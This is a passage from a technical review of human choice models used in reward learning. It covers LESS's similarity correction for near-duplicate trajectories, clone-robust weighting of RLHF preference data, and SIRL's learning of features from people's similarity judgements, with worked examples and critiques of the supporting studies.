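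### What people chose

Bobu and colleagues tested the prediction online with 80 participants, three of whom they excluded. The 40 people in the control condition chose between one route on the left and one on the right. The 37 in the test condition had the same left route but three similar ones on the right. This design is close to the substitution test that Tran and colleagues ask for, which can distinguish a model with correlated options from one with independent options.

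In the control condition, 19 participants (47.5%) went left and 21 went right. If the two extra right-hand routes are just copies, as LESS assumes, the share going left should stay the same. If each of the three right-hand routes attracts people separately, the share should drop to 19 ÷ (19 + 3 × 21), or 23%. In the test group, 15 of 37 people (41%) went left.

The observed share lies between the two predictions and closer to LESS. If the true rate were 23%, as the reward-only model predicts, a group of 37 would produce 15 or more left choices only about 1.4% of the time, so a simple test rejects that prediction. The difference from LESS's 47.5% could be chance, but this doesn't establish that LESS fits, because a group this small would often fail to reveal a moderate error. The data are compatible with any true share between roughly 26% and 57%.

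The evidence against the reward-only model is also weaker than it looks, because the 23% is itself an estimate from the choices of only 40 people. Allowing for chance in both groups, the three right-hand routes together attracted people about as strongly as 1.3 separate routes would have, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 3.3. That interval includes both the 1 implied by LESS and the 3 implied by the reward-only model. The study makes LESS more likely to be the better model, but a replication with a few hundred people could still support either one.

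A larger study of the same design would not show which correction to use. When the extra options are nearly identical, LESS makes the same prediction as a nested logit that groups the right-hand routes, or a model in which an engineer has merged them by hand. Testing the kernel would require routes at a range of distances, to see whether an extra route's effect on people's choices grows with its distance from the others as the Gaussian predicts.

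The result could also be explained without similarity. Suppose a little under half of people firmly prefer the left and the rest firmly prefer the right. Extra routes on the right would then change nobody's side, and the share going left would stay at 47.5%. The study could not detect this because it compared one group of people with another. More generally, Gul and colleagues prove that the probabilities from any attribute rule could also come from people who always take the option they value most, if those values vary at random. For a robot that watches one person, it matters whether the variation is within people or between them. Some of it is certainly within people. In a 1997 experiment that Gul and colleagues cite, 11 of 12 participants did not repeat their choice when they faced the same options again. Asking each participant to choose many times, with and without the extra routes,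 would help to separate the two kinds of variation.

### Simulated choosers

To measure the effect on inference, Bobu and colleagues used small simulated environments where they knew the true reward. They generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from the reward-only model and 1,200 from LESS, then inferred the reward from every set with both models. Each model did best on the demonstrations it had generated.

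Bayesian theory predicts this, since no model of the data does better on average than the true one. In the simulation, the mismatch made inference noticeably worse, whichever of the two models was wrongly assumed. LESS is therefore not a safe default when the chooser's habits are unknown.

In the room with the laptop, someone who treats each of the four routes as a separate option, and is indifferent between them, will go left about one time in four. If they go left twice in eight walks, the reward-only model gives "indifferent" a probability of 0.55, making it the leading hypothesis, while LESS wrongly gives 0.73 to "prefers right". A person might behave this way if they wandered across the room with no plan and so ended up more often on the side with more floor. The simulation can't show how common such people are, and the only evidence on that in *LESS is More* is the online study.

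### A robot arm and twelve people

In the last experiment, twelve people guided a robot arm by hand. The arm has seven joints, so it can move from one place to another in infinitely many ways. The machine can't include them all in the choice set, so it draws a sample, and the reward it infers may depend on which trajectories happen to be sampled.

LESS should reduce this dependence. In the reward-only model, the probability of "prefers left" after a walk to the left rises from 0.50 to 0.68 as the number of right-hand routes in the sample increases from one to thirty. LESS would keep it at 0.50, as long as the sampled routes were near copies of each other.

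On the laptop task, the results agreed with this when the machine learned from one demonstration at a time and had only a few sampled alternatives, as the posteriors from LESS varied less than those from the reward-only model. The task of keeping the arm away from the person's body produced a different pattern. When Bobu and colleagues pooled all twelve demonstrations, the result reversed, and the reward-only model's posteriors varied less.

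Pooling makes any posterior sensitive to the sample. The machine divides by the sum over the choice set once for each demonstration, so with twelve demonstrations a 5% error in the sum compounds to an error of about 80%. This happens in both models, so it doesn't explain why LESS came out worse. However, LESS also estimates the crowding from the same sample, which adds error. Pooling also assumes that all twelve people had the same reward in mind, which may not have been true even though they had the same instructions.

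Steadiness is a limited measure of success, because a model that ignored the demonstrations would produce the same posterior every time. The arm study provides evidence about whether a small sample of trajectories is enough, which matters to engineers because sampling and scoring movements takes time. It provides much less evidence about whether people choose as LESS predicts.

### Whose features

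LESS measures similarity by distance in feature space, so an error in the features can distort the reward, as in any model, and can also make the machine wrong about which options are alike.

If the designer leaves out a feature the person cares about, LESS will treat options as the same when the person regards them as different. For example, two routes may have the same clearance and length, but one of them passes a sleeping dog. Including an irrelevant feature, such as the angle of the walker's elbow, makes LESS treat routes as different when the walker regards them as the same. The reward formula can give a useless feature a weight of zero, but the kernel has no such weights, so the feature still reduces the measured similarity between trajectories.

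Units matter for a similar reason. If an engineer switches clearance from metres to centimetres, a weight a hundred times smaller offsets the change in the reward model. In the kernel, however, clearance now counts a hundred times more relative to length, so length hardly affects similarity. Putting all features on a common scale avoids this problem, but the choice of scale is another assumption about what the person notices.

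Routes that are far apart in the room can also be close in feature space. Suppose the table stands in the exact centre, so that left and right routes have the same clearance and length. LESS then places all four routes at one point in feature space and predicts that the person will go left one time in four, as the reward-only model does. This makes the prediction of which way the person will walk poor, but it doesn't harm the inferred weights, because every candidate reward function built from clearance and length gives the four routes equal reward.

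One remedy, suggested by the theory of Gul and colleagues, is to let similarity vary with the hypothesis about the person's goal. For a hurried person who doesn't care about clearance, two routes of equal length are duplicates, however far apart they are. LESS uses a single measure of distance for all hypotheses, so it can't represent this. Another remedy is to ask people which trajectories seem alike to them and learn the features from their answers.

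Better features don't determine which trajectories belong in the choice set. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) finds that a robot can learn the wrong reward when it misjudges which trajectories a person is able to show it. LESS doesn't protect against this, because it makes the number of near copies matter less but still has to be told which kinds of route were possible. For example, someone in a wheelchair who can't fit through the gap by the bookcase has to go right. LESS would still give the left-hand route full weight as an alternative, and would raise the probability of "prefers right" from 0.33 to 0.50 after one trip.

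### After 2020

Searches up to October 2026 found no replication of the online study and no direct successor to LESS. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes LESS in a short paragraph as a two-stage choice model, and reports that it captures human feedback more appropriately than the Boltzmann distribution. The choices of 37 people in the test condition are weak evidence for such a general claim. The survey cites no follow-up, and it calls the Boltzmann distribution the most widely used model of feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still presents Boltzmann-rational choice as the standard account of human decisions (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). It proposes varying β so that answers likely to reflect a bias count for less, but keeps the rest of the formula.

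*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes part of the Boltzmann rule's appeal to its simple closed form, whose gradient is easy to compute. LESS keeps most of this advantage because crowding doesn't depend on the reward. The machine can compute crowding once for each choice set and reuse it for every candidate reward function. For a sample of 1,000 trajectories, this means calculating about half a million distances, which a computer can do quickly.

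A stronger reason for the lack of interest is how researchers collect feedback. Much of this work relies on comparisons between two options, where LESS and the Boltzmann rule are identical. If A and B have a similarity of 0.9, both have a crowding of 1.9, so the correction cancels. LESS makes a difference only when there are at least three options, as in demonstrations or when picking the best item from a longer list.

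Some later models change the choice rule for other reasons. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) does so to account for people's consistency. Under the usual model, once the person's current state is known, their earlier actions don't help predict their next one. The paper assumes instead that the person chooses a whole *policy*, a rule for what to do in every state, with a probability that grows exponentially with how well the policy does. Earlier actions then help reveal which policy the person has chosen. Someone who has gone left every morning this week will probably go left tomorrow, even if the two sides are equally good. A model might need to account for both this kind of habit and the crowding that LESS addresses.

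*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) has a two-stage structure like that of LESS. Its simulated demonstrator picks a type of plan, such as going through one intermediate region on the way to the goal, and then picks a trajectory that carries out the plan. Each stage is a Boltzmann choice with its own rationality coefficient, so the model can represent a person who is careful about the overall plan but sloppy in carrying it out, or the reverse. But LESS doesn't sort trajectories into separate groups, and it has only one coefficient.

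The two models also treat the number of routes differently. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, demonstrators tend to prefer plans they can carry out robustly over plans that work only with a lucky execution. Many good routes on one side can then be a reason to choose that side, so part of the ln 3 bonus that the reward-only model gives to three right-hand routes may reflect a real preference. Someone carrying a full mug, for example, might well favour the side where a small stumble does no harm. LESS would remove most of that bonus unless the designer had included room for error among the features.

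## Do near-duplicates also distort what is learned from comparisons of language-model answers?

Developers usually collect feedback on language models as comparisons between two options, and LESS has no effect on a comparison of this kind. Near-duplicates can still distort what a machine learns from these comparisons, because they change the mix of comparisons in the dataset.

### One reward for many people

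A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An answer is therefore a trajectory in which each state is the text so far and each action is the next token. Developers sample two answers to the same question and ask a human annotator which is better. They use the Bradley-Terry model to fit a *reward model*, a neural network that maps a question and a whole answer to a single number. They then train the language model to write answers that get high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

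Many annotators compare the answers, but each answer gets only one reward. If the annotators all want the same thing and choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, duplicates do little harm. Given enough data, the fitted rewards reproduce how often each answer beats each of the others, regardless of how often each one appears. If the annotators disagree, there may be no set of rewards that reproduces all these win rates, in which case the fitted rewards can only approximate them.

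*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the compromise exactly for the ideal case of unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any number. The fitted rewards then rank the answers by their average win rate against the answers in the dataset. Voting theorists call this the Borda count, and have long known that adding a near-copy of one candidate can change who wins.

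### A copy of the worst answer

Suppose people ask a chatbot how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the dataset contains a brief answer, a detailed one and a rambling one. Seventy per cent of annotators prefer short answers and rank the brief answer first, then the detailed one, then the rambling one. The other thirty per cent want detail and rank the detailed answer first, then the rambling one, then the brief one. For simplicity, assume that annotators always follow their ranking and choose between copies of the same answer with equal probability. By the usual convention, each answer also counts as winning half the time against itself.

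| | Against brief | Against detailed | Against rambling | Average over three answers | Average with a second rambling answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Detailed | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Rambling | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

With three answers, one brief, one detailed and one rambling, the brief one gets the highest reward. Adding a paraphrase of the rambling answer raises the detailed answer's reward above the brief one's, although seven in ten annotators still prefer the brief one. Everybody prefers the detailed answer to the rambling one, so the paraphrase adds another comparison that the detailed answer wins every time.

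Fitting the Bradley-Terry model without a penalty on large rewards gives the brief answer a reward 0.16 higher than the detailed answer's before the copy is added, and 0.27 lower afterwards. Halpern and colleagues warn that training the language model hard against a reward can magnify small gaps like these. If the training multiplies an answer's original probability by exp(10 × reward), the first gap favours the brief answer by about 5 to 1 and the second favours the detailed answer by about 14 to 1.

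This can happen by accident. A language model tends to produce a few kinds of answer repeatedly, so the number of rambling answers in the dataset partly reflects how often the model produces them. Someone could also do it on purpose. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out that it is fairly easy to copy a model's answers, or even a whole model, and make small changes.

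### What robustness requires

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn the complaint into a definition. A learning method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for any set of answers and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a new answer within ε of an existing one has two effects at most:

- the new answer and its neighbour get rewards within δ of each other;
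- the reward of every answer already in the set changes by no more than δ.

The definition assumes that the observed win rates match those of the whole population. Without that assumption, a copy could add useful data about its neighbour, and the rewards should change.

The standard method fits the Bradley-Terry model by *regularised maximum likelihood*, choosing the rewards that make the observed answers most probable, with a small penalty on large rewards. To prove that it isn't robust, Procaccia and colleagues need only one population in which a copy changes the winner. They use three types of annotator, each with Bradley-Terry noise, and three answers. The answers' total win rates are 1.59, 1.50 and 1.41. After the third answer is duplicated, the second overtakes the first, 2.14 to 2.04. Because the copy is exact, its distance from the original is zero, so no choice of ε can keep the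 change within a small δ.

### Giving crowded answers less weight

Near-copies of an answer, like neighbouring routes across a floor, are hard to merge cleanly, so Procaccia and colleagues instead give each answer a weight, w, and minimise

loss = −(the sum, over pairs of answers x and y, of w(x) × w(y) × share preferring x to y × ln P(x over y)) + (λ/2) × (the sum, over answers x, of w(x) × R(x)²)

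Here λ sets the strength of the penalty on large rewards. The weight of an answer is the fraction of the space of all possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. This is the *weighted maximum-likelihood estimator*, and it ranks answers by a weighted average win rate:

weighted average win rate of x = the sum, over answers y, of w(y) × share preferring x to y

For example, if three answers lie at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last answer at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and leaves 0.42 for the last answer and its copy combined.

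In the carpet example, suppose each of the three kinds of answer takes up a third of the space. The two rambling answers then get a sixth each, the averages return to 0.63, 0.60 and 0.27, and the brief answer ranks first again.

The general proof uses the same idea. A near-copy takes nearly all its weight from its neighbour. Procaccia and colleagues assume that annotators' rewards change only gradually with distance, so the copy also has nearly the same win rates as its neighbour. The loss therefore hardly changes, and because the penalty on large rewards gives it a sharp enough minimum, the rewards that minimise it hardly change either. The bound on their change shrinks with the square root of the distance between the copy and its neighbour, so halving the bound requires a copy four times closer.

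The bound gets looser when λ is small or when some answer has very little weight, and the required ε depends on the answers already in the set. Halpern and colleagues restate the definition with a single ε for all sets, which is a stronger condition than the original proof supports. Robustness also doesn't imply accuracy, since a method that gave every answer a reward of zero would satisfy the definition.

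### Weighting the data or changing the model of the choice

Both LESS and the weighted estimator give less weight to items with close neighbours, but they correct different errors. LESS changes the predicted probability that a person will choose an option, and still counts each observed choice once. The weighted estimator changes how much each comparison counts, without changing the predicted choice between two answers.

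So neither can replace the other. In the carpet example, the annotator never has to consider the copy as an extra option, so a better model of how people choose among similar options wouldn't help.

The reverse happens when annotators pick the best answer from a longer list. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where each question has one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. Even when a large majority of annotators prefer the GPT-4 answers, the standard method learns a higher reward for the GPT-3.5 ones. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer GPT-4's style and pick one of its three answers at random. Each GPT-4 answer is then chosen 23% of the time and the GPT-3.5 answer 30% of the time, so a reward-only choice model ranks GPT-3.5 higher. LESS would divide the weight of each GPT-4 answer by about three and recover the 70% preference. Reweighting the questions would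 not help, because they all have the same mix of answers.

Xu and colleagues say the flaw is "not pronounced" with ordinary pairs. That is true of the choice itself, but the carpet example shows that a dataset made only of pairs can still distort what is learned when annotators disagree.

### Who decides what counts as close

The weighted estimator stops the number of copies from determining the result, but the weight of each kind of answer must then be set some other way. In the carpet example, the brief answer ranks first only while rambling answers have less than 40% of the total weight. One rambling answer out of three gives them 33%, and two out of four gives them 50%. If rambling answers occupied half the space of possible answers, the weighted estimator would rank the detailed answer first even with no copies in the dataset.

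For text, Procaccia and colleagues suggest measuring distance between *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text's content. As with the features in LESS, these distances can differ from what people care about. "Take two tablets" and "take twelve tablets" may have similar embeddings, but sensible people would value them differently, so it would be a poor assumption that rewards change gradually with distance. Answers that are close in people's rankings can also differ greatly in content. In voting theory, candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them, and *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* notes that two extremists from opposite ends of politics would be clones if every voter ranked both at the bottom.

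The boundary of the space also matters. In their experiment, Procaccia and colleagues used 1,500-dimensional embeddings and treated a unit cube as the space of possible answers. A random point in that cube is typically about 22 units from the origin, whereas OpenAI's embeddings have length 1, so no two answers can be more than 2 units apart. Almost all of the cube is therefore very far from any real answer, and an answer's share of it probably has little to do with how people see the answer. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that the cube may include many unreasonable answers, and they got similar results with a space closer to the observed answers.

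Halpern and colleagues accept that the method removes the need to detect duplicates but requires someone to specify when answers count as close. This is still progress if developers can agree on a distance before they see whose preferences it favours. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), who study news feeds in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, argue for choosing the distance openly and by agreement, because it affects which posts people see and who earns money from them.

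### Should common answers count for more?

Berriaud and colleagues worry mainly that people and algorithms mistake frequency for consensus. A campaign can post thousands of variations on a claim, and each repetition makes the claim seem more widely held. Similarly, when a language model generates the answers, its frequent rambling is not evidence that anyone likes rambling. The weighted estimator ignores how often similar answers appear but still counts how many annotators prefer one answer to another, which does reflect people's views.

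There is a reasonable case against Procaccia and colleagues' weights when the reward model is meant to improve a particular chatbot, because it then needs to be most accurate on the answers that chatbot writes. An answer's average win rate against those answers measures how often people would prefer it to what they would otherwise have got. The weights instead approximate an average over every possible answer, including ones that no chatbot would produce.

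How often a trajectory occurs is also evidence when people produce the trajectories themselves. If twelve people carry their mugs round the left of the table, their walks look alike because they all made the same choice. Giving the twelve walks the combined weight of a single walk would discard most of what they reveal about the group.

### Costs and tests

In high dimensions, nobody can calculate the exact weights, so Procaccia and colleagues estimated them by sampling 100,000 random points and finding the nearest answer to each. With about 2,000 answers, that is an average of only 50 points per answer. Reweighting also wastes some of the annotators' work, since comparisons involving crowded answers count for less.

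Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object that the weights can jump at exact copies and that very close answers can get very different weights. In the square, for example, the answer at (1, 1) gets a weight of 0.025 and its near-copy gets 0.395. In theory this doesn't harm the rewards, because the two answers have nearly the same win rates and only their combined weight matters. But with few comparisons per answer, the result would depend heavily on the noisy data for one of the two answers.

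Berriaud and colleagues' later method avoids the jumps and doesn't require defining a space of all possible answers. It links every pair of answers closer than some threshold, groups answers that have exactly the same links, gives each group an equal share of the weight, and averages the result over a range of thresholds. Suppose the two rambling answers in the carpet example are 0.1 apart, all other distances are greater than 1, and the thresholds run evenly from 0 to 1. The rambling answers then get 35% of the weight between them, so the brief answer stays ahead. The method works with any distance, but its worst-case running time grows faster than the square of the number of answers, so it could be too slow for large datasets.

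The evidence that the weighted estimator helps in practice is thin. Procaccia and colleagues used a small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, to write descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and then to simulate three types of annotator with different tastes. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, to serve as near-duplicates of the food ones. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. With the standard method, adding the restaurant descriptions changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weighted estimator, the average rewards stayed roughly the same.

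This confirms that the problem can still occur when exact win rates are replaced by a neural network trained on one comparison per answer. But the simulated tastes closely follow the population used in the proof, and Procaccia and colleagues say that the study doesn't show how common clones are in practice. Halpern and colleagues' June 2026 discussion of clones cites no test on human preference data. A useful first test would be to remove near-copies at random from an existing dataset with many annotators and measure how much the rewards change.

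Some other ways of combining preferences are less sensitive to copies and don't require measuring the distance between answers. A *maximal lottery* is a random mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. In the carpet example, it always picks the brief answer, which beats every other answer by 70 to 30 however many rambling ones there are. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with synthetic preferences in which adding a third option made standard training switch almost entirely from one answer to another, while the lottery's choice stayed the same. Halpern and colleagues caution that this protection covers only exact copies, and that a near-copy can change the lottery however close it is to the original.

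## What can be learned by asking people which behaviours are alike?

LESS and the clone-robust reward models both need an engineer to supply a measure of how close two options are. *SIRL* (Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning) instead learns the measure from people's similarity judgements. Bobu and colleagues use these judgements to train an embedding, which represents each trajectory as a short list of numbers. When the robot later learns a reward from comparisons, it uses the embedding in place of hand-written features.

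Asking people which behaviours are alike is meant to separate learning the features from learning their weights, which most methods do together. A robot that learns both from the same comparisons can easily pick up a property that merely happened to go with the preferred trajectories, and the reward it learns will then fail in a new setting. Engineers could ask people to teach each feature separately, but people can't always break down what they care about into teachable parts. Saying which two trajectories are alike only requires people to use their concepts, without naming them.

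### From an answer to an embedding

The answer to a yes-or-no question, such as "are these two alike?", depends on how close each person thinks two behaviours must be to count as alike. Numerical scores have a similar problem because people use the scale differently, as *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) notes in a comparison of how people and language models judge words. Asking which two of three behaviours are most alike avoids both problems.

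Call the chosen pair P and Q, and the odd one out N. The robot trains a neural network to produce embeddings that make the following *triplet loss* small:

distance(A, B) = the sum, over the numbers in the embedding, of (A's number − B's number)²

loss = max(distance(P, Q) − distance(P, N) + α, 0) + max(distance(P, Q) − distance(Q, N) + α, 0)

The margin, α, sets how much further away the odd one out has to be. The usual triplet loss has only one of these terms because it measures every distance from a single reference example. Here P and Q are interchangeable, so the formula has one term with each as the reference.

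Suppose the room with the laptop has its right-hand side cleared, so that a walker can swing wide of the table there too. The robot shows a person three walks: one on the left, one wide on the right, and one close to the laptop on the right. The person says the left walk and the wide right walk are most alike, since both keep the mug away from the laptop. The table shows what happens if the embedding has two numbers, the margin is 1, and the robot moves each point one small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

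| | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Left walk | (0, 0) | (0.6, −0.2) |
| Wide right walk | (2, 0) | (1.4, −0.2) |
| Close right walk | (1, 1) | (1, 1.4) |
| Distance between the chosen pair | 4 | 0.64 |
| Distance from each of them to the close walk | 2 | 2.72 |
| Loss | 6 | 0 |

Before the step, each term is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. Afterwards it is 0.64 − 2.72 + 1 = −1.08, which counts as zero, so this answer causes no further change. The second number in the embedding now separates the close walk from the other two and has begun to measure clearance. A real system adjusts the network rather than the points, so one answer also shifts the embeddings of walks that nobody has judged.

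Giving every walk the same embedding would not reduce the loss to zero, because each answer would then add 2α. But the answers only show which distances are larger, and the margin sets the overall scale, so an engineer who used this embedding inside LESS would still have to choose the bandwidth.

### Features that one task hides

Asking people which of two behaviours is better reveals a feature only if it affects their reward at the time. For example, a walker in a hurry may give clearance no weight, so their preferences between walks reveal nothing about it. They may still group walks by clearance, because it mattered on other days when they were carrying full mugs.

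Comparisons can also lose information when every feature matters. Suppose a robot arm can carry a mug high or low, and near a laptop or far from it. On Monday its owner wants the mug high and far from the laptop, and on Tuesday high and near it.

| Trajectory | Height | Distance from laptop | Monday's reward (height + distance) | Tuesday's reward (height − distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
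| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A network can fit Monday's comparisons using only the sum of the two features, so it can give A and B the same embedding. No reward function built on that embedding could then give A a higher reward than B on Tuesday. If the robot instead asks which two are most alike, the owner will pair C with either A or B, because A and B differ in both features. The loss will then move A and B apart in the embedding.

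This argument assumes that people consider all their tasks when they answer. Someone who thinks only about Monday's task might see A and B as alike because they are equally good for it.

### Tests with simulated people

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method in two simulated environments. One was a five-by-five grid with two obstacles and a laptop, where 19 numbers described a trajectory. In the other, a seven-joint robot arm moved over a table near a laptop and a person. Each trajectory had 21 states of 97 numbers, or 2,037 inputs. In both environments, the simulated person cared about four features. For the arm, these were its height above the table, whether it held a cup upright, and its horizontal distances from the laptop and from the person.

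They trained embeddings on 100 to 1,000 similarity answers and measured their *feature error* and *preference accuracy*. To measure feature error, they froze the embedding, fitted a linear model to predict the four true features from it, and calculated the mean squared error on held-out trajectories. To measure preference accuracy, they picked 20 reward functions at random, trained a reward model for each on 10 to 190 comparisons, and counted how often it predicted the preferred trajectory in new pairs.

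Some of the competing embeddings came from the same number of comparisons, either all made by one simulated person who weighted the features equally or divided among 10 or 50 people with different rewards. Another came from a network that learned to compress and reconstruct trajectories without human input. The last came from a network with random weights.

With 1,000 answers, similarity training gave the lowest feature error and the highest preference accuracy in both environments. On the grid, 100 answers gave nearly the same preference accuracy as 1,000. On the arm, reward models built on an embedding trained on 100 similarity answers alone did about as well as guessing. Similarity training outperformed the alternatives only with more data. First training the network to reconstruct trajectories helped on the grid but hurt on the arm.

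The random embedding often beat the ones trained on comparisons. Every method except SIRL worked better when the embedding could keep changing while the robot learned the reward, so using a random embedding amounts to learning the reward from scratch. A network trained on other people's comparisons starts with features that fitted those people's rewards, and some of those features are accidents of the data that further training has to undo. Spreading the comparisons over more people covers more rewards, but 1,000 comparisons from 50 people is only 20 per person.

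These results are close to a best case. The simulated person calculated the four true features and always picked the closest pair, using the same kind of distance as the loss. Real people make mistakes and may judge similarity differently.

The comparison with the random embedding was also uneven, because on the arm the robot had up to 1,000 similarity answers before it started to learn any particular reward, and the random embedding had no extra data in their place. If one owner has one fixed preference, 1,000 further comparisons from that owner might well work better. Similarity answers are more worthwhile when many people or tasks share an embedding, since 1,000 answers spread over the 20 test rewards come to 50 each.

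Researchers can measure feature error only if they already know the true features. Outside a simulation, an engineer could hold back some of the similarity answers and check how accurately the embedding predicts them. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023), which uses human judgements of similarity to help algorithms generate varied results, found that this accuracy correlated with the system's overall performance. Tracking the accuracy could therefore help an engineer decide when to stop collecting answers.

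### Ten people and a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues then recruited ten people aged 20 to 28 from a university campus, most with a technical background. The simulated arm now had only two relevant features, its height above the table and its distance from the laptop. Participants could rotate the view and replay each movement. The researchers explained the two features, gave examples of preferences someone might have, and collected 100 similarity answers from each person. They then assigned each participant a scenario and collected 100 comparisons. In one scenario, smoke in the kitchen made it important for the arm to stay high above the table.

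The researchers trained one embedding on all 1,000 similarity answers. Its feature error was about half that of a random embedding, the only baseline in the study. To measure preference accuracy, they trained a reward model for each person on 70 of that person's comparisons and tested it on the other 30. Accuracy was higher with the similarity embedding than with the random one (p = 0.025), but the advantage was much smaller than in simulation. Accuracy was also higher when the embedding was trained only on the other nine people's answers (p = 0.043), so a new user could benefit without answering any similarity questions.

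That last result is the most useful for anyone building such a robot, but it comes from ten similar people who had all heard the same explanation. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they had almost "engineered" the participants' idea of the task. The study is therefore evidence that people can convey two features by judging which behaviours are alike, once they have been told what the features are. It doesn't show whether the same questions would uncover features the researchers hadn't thought of, and finding those is the main reason to ask such questions.

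The small gain in accuracy probably has several causes. Some participants found that trajectories looked more or less alike depending on the angle of view. Some had trouble deciding whether two movements at the same height were more alike than two at the same distance from the laptop. The comparisons were also noisy, since accuracy rose slightly when the researchers replaced them with simulated ones. The embedding may also have mixed the two features, as it worked slightly better for the six people whose assigned preference involved both.

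### Which features, but not which direction

The loss uses distances between trajectories but no rewards. If a person who wants the mug far from the laptop decides they want it close, every weight on clearance changes sign, but the distances and the person's answers stay the same. The worked triplet has the same ambiguity. The close walk ended with the higher second number only because it started with the higher one. Starting from (1, −1) instead would have given it the lower number with the same loss.

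An answer that is equally probable under two hypotheses leaves their odds unchanged. Suppose the machine gives a probability of 0.5 each to "keep away from the laptop" and "keep near the laptop", and similarity answers are equally probable under both. After 1,000 of these answers, it will have a much better measure of distance from the laptop, but both probabilities will still be 0.5. A single answer about whether the person prefers the wide walk or the close one would start to shift them.

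People might let important features count for more when they judge likeness, so that

distance(A, B) = w₁² × (difference in height)² + w₂² × (difference in laptop distance)²

The answers would then give information about the size of each weight but not its sign, because squaring removes the sign. With four features, 16 combinations of signs would fit the data equally well. Four error-free comparisons, one per feature, could determine the signs if the two trajectories in each comparison differed only in that feature.

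At the extreme, someone might call two trajectories alike only if they were about equally good. The distance between them would then be the squared difference in reward, (R(A) − R(B))². These answers could reveal that height and distance from the laptop affect the reward in the same direction, because raising one could make up for lowering the other. But reversing the sign of the whole reward would still leave every distance unchanged.

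There is some evidence that real judgements aren't quite so symmetrical. *A General Valence Asymmetry in Similarity* (Koch, Alves and colleagues, 2016) examines the claim that good things are more alike than bad ones. According to *Is good more alike than bad?*, people in studies who arranged words in space placed positive words closer together than negative ones.

*Valence Asymmetry in Cognition* gives two explanations for why good things are more alike than bad things. One is that moderate amounts of most things are good, while too little and too much are both bad, so bad things lie at opposite ends of a scale. The other, borrowed from the opening of *Anna Karenina*, is that something has to be right in every respect to be good, so a single fault makes it bad. For example, a good coffee delivery keeps the mug level, avoids the laptop and arrives on time, but a delivery can go wrong in many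 different ways.

If this holds for trajectories, a tight cluster of similar behaviours would be weak evidence that people like them. Asking for a few comparisons is much safer than relying on this evidence, because clusters have other causes. In the original room, the routes on the right were close together because of the furniture, and the careful walker wanted to avoid all of them.

### Can people judge likeness without weighing their preferences?

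SIRL depends on similarity answers staying the same when the task changes. This is likely if one of the three trajectories is clearly the odd one out. But suppose A is low and far from the laptop, B is high and far from it, and C is low and near it. A shares its distance with B and its height with C, so the answer depends on which feature seems more important. A and B may seem most alike when the owner is worried about spilling coffee on the laptop, but A and C may seem most alike when the owner is worried about dropping a favourite mug.

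People's judgements of similarity depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts Tversky's 1977 argument that similarity can't be a distance, because these judgements vary with context and can be asymmetric (people may find A more like B than B is like A). In 1986 Nosofsky showed that a distance can predict the judgements very well if each dimension has a weight that suits the context. SIRL learns one embedding with one fixed distance, so if the answers come from different contexts, that distance has to be a compromise between them.

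Goals can greatly change what matters about an object. In *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, 30 people rated how useful 120 items would be for starting a fire and for anchoring a boat. The ratings for the two goals shared only about 1.4% of their variance. This experiment measured usefulness rather than likeness, but anyone who grouped the items by usefulness would group them quite differently for each goal.

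One remedy is to tell people which kind of similarity to judge. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes a task in which researchers asked people to pick the two objects most similar in appearance, in concept, or in where they would expect to find them. A candle is similar to a torch in how it is used, but to a birthday cake in where people find it. A robot's designer could likewise ask which two movements are most alike in how they treat the laptop. But the designer has to know about the laptop to ask this, and the more specific the question, the less the answer can reveal about features the designer has missed.

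In the user study, participants judged similarity before they received their assigned preferences, so those preferences can't have influenced the answers. Participants presumably had their own views about coffee and laptops, though, which could have. Researchers could test this directly by asking the same people about the same triplets under two opposite scenarios and counting how many answers change. If many did, similarity answers would contain some information about current preferences, and an embedding from one task would transfer less well to another.

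People also disagree with one another. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, asked people to pick the odd one out of three images. Agreement was 89% when the images tested a clear category boundary, but only 62% when they came from broadly different categories (guessing would give 33%). No comparable figures exist for the ten people who judged the robot arm, but people probably often disagree about trade-offs like the one between A, B and C.

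Bobu and colleagues noticed that some triplets took participants longer than others, and suggest treating slow answers as less certain. The image study gives this some support. Muttenthaler and colleagues used response times as a sign of people's uncertainty. After they trained their models on human judgements, the models' uncertainty correlated with those times at about 0.5 on the broad categories.

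### Other ways to find the features

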